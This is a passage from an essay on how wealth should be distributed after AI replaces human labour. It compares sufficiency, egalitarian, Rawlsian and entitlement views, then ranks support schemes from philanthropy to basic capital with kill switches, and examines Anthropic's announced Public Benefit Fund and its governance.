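Brennan and van der Vossen's reply to Murphy and Nagel applies here. Even if all property depends on law, some kinds may deserve more protection than others, and modest retirement savings are a better candidate than $10 trillion. Murphy and Nagel's view also gives less protection against people powerful enough to rewrite the law. If the owners of an AI company took over a legislature and voted themselves everyone's land, Murphy and Nagel could call the new law unjust, but they would need a theory of justice to show why, while a defender of existing titles would only have to point to the land register.

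### Three verdicts on a thousandfold gain

Suppose Carl had no wealth before the transition, like about a quarter of Americans, some of whom owe more than they own. Even if the transition multiplied existing wealth by a thousand, Carl would still have nothing, and he could no longer earn a living.

A *sufficiency view* holds that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level doesn't matter in itself. Someone who holds it would accept Ana having $10 million, however much Ben had, but would insist on helping Carl. A one-off tax of 1 per cent on Ben's fortune would raise $100 billion, or $100,000 for each of a million people like Carl.

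thezvi holds a view close to this one and would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, along with an end to ageing, in a world where other people owned galaxies. He allows that the good objection is that great wealth becomes power. If Ben could buy elections or an army of drones, he could take away what Ana and Carl had. A sufficiency view would then support a limit on Ben's fortune too, as a way of keeping everyone else secure.

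An egalitarian objects to the inequality both before and after the transition. The ratio of Ben's wealth to Ana's hasn't changed, but the gap has grown from about $10 billion to about $10 trillion. Ana is no better able to buy goods in fixed supply, because Ben can still outbid her, as Cohen feared Chamberlain would outbid his fans.

A Rawlsian egalitarian would ask whether Ben's fortune makes Carl better off than he would be under any other arrangement. In an economy that depends on human effort, high rewards may encourage work that benefits the poor, but that defence weakens once machines do the work. thezvi replies that even if robots worked just as hard under any tax, the tax would change what their owners directed them to do. He also reports an economist's proposal to tax spending instead, to avoid discouraging investment. If growth would help Carl enough, the difference principle could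 still allow Ben to stay rich, though it is hard to believe that this would require a fortune of $10 trillion.

An entitlement theorist can't tell from these figures whether the distribution is just. If Ana and Ben acquired their shares justly and the growth came from free exchange, both may keep everything. If Ben's fortune came from fraud, he must return what he owes, even if that leaves his victims richer than anyone needs to be. Carl has a claim only if someone wronged him or his family, or if the proviso applies to him. Otherwise he has to rely on gifts.

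### From gifts to kill switches

Researchers have proposed many ways to support people like Carl. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main ones by how much control they give people over capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do the work people do now. The last column of the table adds what Carl could do if his payments stopped.

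| Scheme | Who controls the capital | What Carl could do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Its private owners | Ask for help |
| Universal basic income | Its private owners, whom the state taxes | Vote for another government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Vote for another government |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Vote as a shareholder or sell shares |
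| Basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen, legally and physically | Shut down a machine |

Under basic capital, Carl would get shares and live on the dividends, which he would receive wherever the company moved. With a kill switch, he could also direct, stop or destroy some valuable equipment, much as workers stop production when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this would be immensely risky if done badly, and offer it mainly to illustrate one end of the scale. One risk is that someone who could shut down part of a power grid could blackmail everyone who depended on it.

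People who want citizens to have more than a basic income worry that the income would depend on the goodwill of the powerful. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that modern states treat people well partly because they need educated workers and prosperous taxpayers, and that AI would remove that incentive. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little. That is encouraging, but those people have working relatives who vote and expect to grow old themselves, and there has not yet been a welfare state in which almost no one works.

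People could use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might provide capital directly: people may save too little, widely spread ownership may protect everyone from a few owners, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

A single grant of basic capital would resemble a starting-gate principle, since everyone would receive a share and could then trade freely. Some people would sell or lose their shares, and after a few decades their children might be in Carl's position. The state could prevent this by banning sales, as some proposals would, or by giving every newborn a new share. Nozick would object to both measures because each keeps interfering with what owners do, but without either measure, the scheme would protect only the first generation.

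### A voluntary fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The scheme needs no tax. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

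Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the company's stock-market filing eight days later. The filing records a contribution of 846,840,960 shares and doesn't mention a stockholder vote. Anthropic's board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price stays 50 per cent above the last milestone. The starting point is $83, the price at which the company went public, so the first milestone is $124.50. At $83 a share, the original contribution is worth about $70 billion, or about $8.50 per person worldwide.

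The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, and Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away until the board approves another arrangement. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the other three are elected in a vote in which the founders hold a 50.1 per cent majority. The trustees choose their own successors, and the people who might benefit from the fund do not elect any trustees or directors.

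This places the fund at the philanthropic end of Trammell and Ho's scale, but the board could change the fund's position. Selling the shares and sending people regular payments would resemble a small, private basic income, while giving people the shares themselves would be closer to basic capital. The fund's shares carry no votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that shares of this class generally become voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner.

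Nozick's followers should prefer such a fund to Senator Sanders's plan to force the transfer of half of each large AI company, provided the owners really agreed to the fund. When the fund gives its shares away, someone who owned 1 per cent of the company will own about 0.95 per cent. People who bought shares at the public offering could read about this dilution before buying. Earlier investors agreed only if they approved the gift or had accepted rules that let the board make it.

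A voluntary fund also gets money only from companies that choose to create one. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy alone after AGI, since donors can stop giving. Unwilling owners would have to pay a tax too, but only while the government could still collect it. Carl would have no legal claim if Anthropic's board gave him nothing. If a law granted him a share, he could sue for it, as long as the company still had to obey the courts.
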